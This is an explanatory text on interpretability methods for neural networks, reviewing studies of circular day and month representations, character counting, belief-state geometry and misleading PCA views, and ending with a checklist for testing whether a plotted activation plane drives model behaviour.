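Calendar order is better evidence for months than for days because twelve points on a ring have about 20 million possible orders, if the starting point and direction don't matter, while seven points have only 360. Someone who looks through a few hundred combinations of layers and components could therefore find the days in the right order by luck.

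Engels and colleagues then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 weekday questions right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. At many layers in both models, the vectors at the starting day or month formed a circle when projected onto their first two principal components.

For the causal test, they used the labels to fit a circle, with a linear map from the first five principal components to the points (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), where α is the number of the day. They then moved the vector to another day's point on this circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the model's output toward the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. The circle was therefore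 nearly sufficient. The effect faded at layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token, so a test at a later layer would have given a misleading negative result.

GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions correctly in one set and 10 of 144 in the other. Guessing among the valid answers would get 7 and 12 right. A clear shape in a plot therefore doesn't show that the model can use it to calculate.

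Even a model that gets the answers right may not use the circle to compute them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, which argues that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with base-10 addition. This could be compatible with the intervention, since changing the circle may change which day the model reads, however it then adds.

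### What lies between the days

Readers who see seven days on a circle will naturally assume that a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday means something. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where the point for "very early on Monday" moved towards Sunday and the point for "very late on Monday" moved towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

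Gupta and colleagues tested the idea with more controls, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They combined 22 clock times with the seven days in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" and ran PCA on the activation vectors at the name of the day. The first component varied with the time, and the days formed a ring in the second and third.

The times also caused a small shift within the ring's plane, in the direction that Engels and colleagues reported. This shift was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size.

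They then used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector along the ring, up to halfway to the next day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A random change of the same length, perpendicular to the ring, changed it by less than 0.03 hours. Using the part of the early-late difference that lies outside the plane, at the same length, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This makes the negative result convincing, because it shows that a change of that size can move the prediction.

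The results also depended on the layer. In an earlier 2026 study, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues moved vectors around the ring at a late layer, and the model's output changed smoothly. When Gupta and colleagues did this at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, so the ring behaved more like seven separate places.

In ordinary text, the words before a day can hide the gaps between days on the ring, because they shift all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues plotted days from tens of thousands of web excerpts. The dots for a single day had a spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart, so the gaps looked full. The researchers then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven vectors from each one. The spread fell to 0.23 times the radius, and seven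 separate clusters appeared.

An average can also fall where there are few vectors. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vectors stayed near one day or the other and moved towards the centre of the ring as the sentence became less certain. The average of a group near Monday and a group near Tuesday would lie between them.

These results may not apply to concepts that really are continuous, such as colour. Part of the step-like pattern came from the model's tendency to predict the names of days, although a weaker pattern remained after Gupta and colleagues excluded those words.

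### Counting characters

In text with a fixed line width, a language model has to work out when the next word won't fit on the line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. For each count from 1 to 150 characters since the last line break, they averaged the layer 2 vectors of all tokens at that count, then ran PCA on the 150 averages.

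The averages formed a twisting curve, and six components accounted for 95% of their variance. A two-dimensional plot can therefore show only part of the curve's shape.

The 95% is weaker evidence of a special structure than it seems. If the averages change gradually from one count to the next, they resemble the steps of a random walk. The first six components of a long random walk with no structure account for 6/π² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + 1/25 + 1/36), or about 91%, of the variance, by the formula given earlier.

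The causal tests are more informative. Gurnee and colleagues removed the count subspace, spanned by the leading components, at one early layer, and compared this with removing a random subspace of the same dimension. Removing the count subspace made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. This difference between line breaks and other tokens is better evidence than the comparison with the random subspace, which is a weak control because removing it probably took less out of the vectors.

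The researchers also changed the count itself. In one prompt, the line had 42 characters and an implicit limit of 50, and the next word, "aluminum", needed nine with its space. They subtracted the average vector for the original count and added the average for another count. Changing only the six components, at three early layers and the last two tokens, changed whether the model broke the line. This tests what a position on the curve means, which removing the subspace can't do.

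### When the target shapes the picture

These studies used labels to different degrees:

| Study | Source of the axes | Role of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | PCA of all statements | Colouring the dots |
| Engels and colleagues, GPT-2 | PCA of one dictionary group | Choosing which group and components to show |
| Gurnee and colleagues | PCA of 150 averages | Averaging out everything except the count |
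| Engels and colleagues, causal test | Regression onto a circle | Fitting the axes |

The appearance of a view provides weaker evidence about the activations the more the labels shape that view. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example, a regression from activations onto a complicated target.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on strings built from three letters and generated by a process with three hidden states. An observer who knows the process can give each hidden state a probability after every letter. The three probabilities add up to 1, so they define a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible strings form a fractal. The researchers took the 64 numbers a that the model computes at its last layer and fitted a matrix W and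 a vector c so that b ≈ Wa + c, where b holds the three correct probabilities. Plotted in the triangle, the fitted values Wa + c closely resembled the fractal.

Like LDA, a regression partly fits chance patterns. With p columns and n rows, it explains on average p/(n − 1) of the variance of a random target on the rows used to fit it, which is 38% for 768 columns and 2,000 rows. It explains none of the variance on new rows. Shai and colleagues therefore fitted the regression on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%, where the fractal still appeared.

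As a control, they kept the same fractal but shuffled which point belonged to which string. The regression then put all the dots near the centre of the triangle, which shows that the method doesn't produce a fractal from just any set of vectors.

Neither check shows that the model learned the structure, because a network with random weights also passes on information about its input, and a regression may recover the target from that. In one experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) recovered a simple property of the input from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Researchers therefore need to run the same regression on an untrained copy of the model or on earlier stages of training. Shai and colleagues ran it on earlier stages and found that the fractal emerged gradually as the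 error fell.

For another process, distances between the fitted points agreed closely with distances between the correct probabilities (R² = 0.95), but much less with distances between next-letter predictions (R² = 0.31). This suggests that the shape doesn't merely reflect the model's next-letter predictions. The shape appeared only in the joined vectors from all the layers. Joining the vectors also gives the regression more columns, so testing it on held-out data is even more important.

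These controls don't test whether the model uses the information. Gupta and colleagues report that Raphaël Sarfati and colleagues (2026) have since studied similar shapes in language models and changed the models' behaviour by intervening on them.

### Simple views that fail on new data

Researchers often plot a few components to predict what a model will do. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by running models on only those components.

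Researchers trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the second layer has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. A plot of the vectors it uses for this search, coloured by nesting depth, suggested that it looks for the last bracket at the current depth. This resembled a solution people had written by hand.

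Friedman and colleagues then kept only the leading components of these vectors, having calculated the components from 1,000 training strings. With four components, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified version often gave different answers. The original also succeeded on strings nested 11 and 12 levels deep, which was deeper than any in training, but a version with eight components failed on them.

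A researcher who relied on the simple view would have underestimated the model. A simplification can also lead researchers to overestimate a model. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to its single best match, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deeply nested strings.

A similar gap appeared in four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java, and simplified versions matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for repeating a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head (a part of a layer that looks up earlier tokens) reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. But there was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code, so new data doesn't always expose the problem.

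One possible cause is that the components came only from familiar data. Including new kinds of input might help. Another possible cause is that the model needs weak components that matter only in difficult cases. The models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one part at a time, so we don't know how large the gap is in a current language model.

### Easy features take the first components

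Lampinen and colleagues studied the second explanation directly. They trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones to output the value of one input, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others is odd, which is hard. The two answers were equally important to its task, and the network learned to give both perfectly on new lists.

In the plot of the first two principal components of the layer before the output, the dots formed two clusters, and a dot's cluster depended entirely on the easy answer. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still gave the easy answer perfectly but was at chance on the hard one. It did no better on the hard answer until they kept at least four components.

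They also showed that the network used the hidden part. Shifting the vectors along the direction for the hard answer reversed that answer without changing the easy one, unless the shift was extremely large. Reversing the hard answer took a smaller shift than reversing the easy one, because the hard answer accounted for less of the variance. This is a real instance of the problem in the earlier three-column example, where PCA discards the column that matters.

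t-SNE did somewhat better when there was only one easy feature. With enough of them, it also showed clear clusters for the easy features and hid the hard one.

A follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in such a network and the hard one about 5%. This is partly because the network learns the easy feature first, and teaching it the hard one first narrowed the gap. The network can also compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one, so the hard feature's contribution can be spread over many directions.

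The pattern has exceptions. In some image classifiers, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and one combination of training settings slightly favoured the hard feature. A reader therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming that every easily learned feature is exaggerated.

"Bias" may also be the wrong word, since the 2025 paper acknowledges that the differences in variance reflect real differences in how the network computes the two features. The experiment was also designed to make both features equally important, which may be unusual. The 2024 paper cites work by Thomas Fel and colleagues on a classifier of ordinary photographs, where simpler features also tended to matter more to the decisions. Variance may therefore be a rough guide to importance in some models, but if a PCA plot doesn't show a feature, that is still poor evidence that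 the model doesn't compute it.

### A checklist for one plot

Suppose the researcher now studies a current open model with 4,096 numbers per vector. She wants to know whether it distinguishes questions from statements before it reaches the punctuation. The results in this example are invented.

1. **Write down the prediction.** Moving a statement's dot to where the matching question lies should make the model more likely to write a question mark and less likely to write a full stop.
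2. **Choose the inputs.** She writes 1,000 pairs such as "Is the train late" and "The train is late", without punctuation. The two sentences have the same words, length and last word, which rules out several simple explanations. She uses 600 pairs to fit the axes, 200 to choose the layer and 200 for the final test, and never splits a pair.
3. **Extract the vectors.** She takes the vector at the last word and records the exact model version, the layer, the point within the layer and any centring or scaling. She avoids the last few layers, where the vector may reflect little more than the next token.
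4. **Draw the view without labels first.** She runs PCA and colours the dots afterwards. Suppose the first two components show topics, with questions and statements mixed. This doesn't settle the matter, so she fits a horizontal axis to the difference between the class averages and uses the first principal component of what remains as the vertical axis.
5. **Compare the fitted view with controls.** On the 200 test pairs, the horizontal position identifies 96% of sentences correctly. With shuffled labels it identifies 50%, and in a copy of the model with random weights 71%. Much of the 96% therefore doesn't depend on training, but the rest does.
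6. **Check the picture and its readers.** She counts false and missing neighbours, repeats the fit on subsets of the pairs, and asks people who haven't seen the labels to classify grey dots.
7. **Change only the plotted plane.** For each test statement, she moves the dot to its partner's position and measures the change in log P("?") − log P("."). On average, it covers 60% of the normal gap between statements and questions. Changes of the same length in 100 random planes cover between −3% and 4%.
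8. **Try new kinds of input.** She adds other languages, longer sentences and cases where form and punctuation disagree, such as "I wonder whether the train is late". If these land among the questions although the model expects a full stop, the horizontal axis tracks more than the coming punctuation mark. She also reruns the causal test on these sentences.
9. **Look for what the view leaves out.** She removes the plane and trains a new probe on the remaining 4,094 dimensions. It still reaches 90%, so the plane is one of several places where the layer carries the distinction.

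What she can claim depends on how many of these tests the plot passes:

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Classes separate in the PCA view | These inputs differ along high-variance directions at this layer |
| A fitted view separates held-out pairs and beats shuffled labels | The layer carries the distinction in linear form |
| It also beats the untrained model | Training made the distinction easier to read |
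| Moving dots within the plane changes the output as predicted, and random planes don't | The output depends on this plane for these inputs |
| The same holds for new kinds of input | The dependence extends to those kinds |

From the English pairs alone, she could write: "At layer 12, positions in a plane fitted to pairs of English questions and statements influence whether this model predicts a question mark. Moving statements to the positions of their matching questions produces 60% of the normal difference in that prediction. Questions and statements also differ outside the plane." To claim that the model represents questions in general this way, she would need the same result for other languages and for indirect questions.
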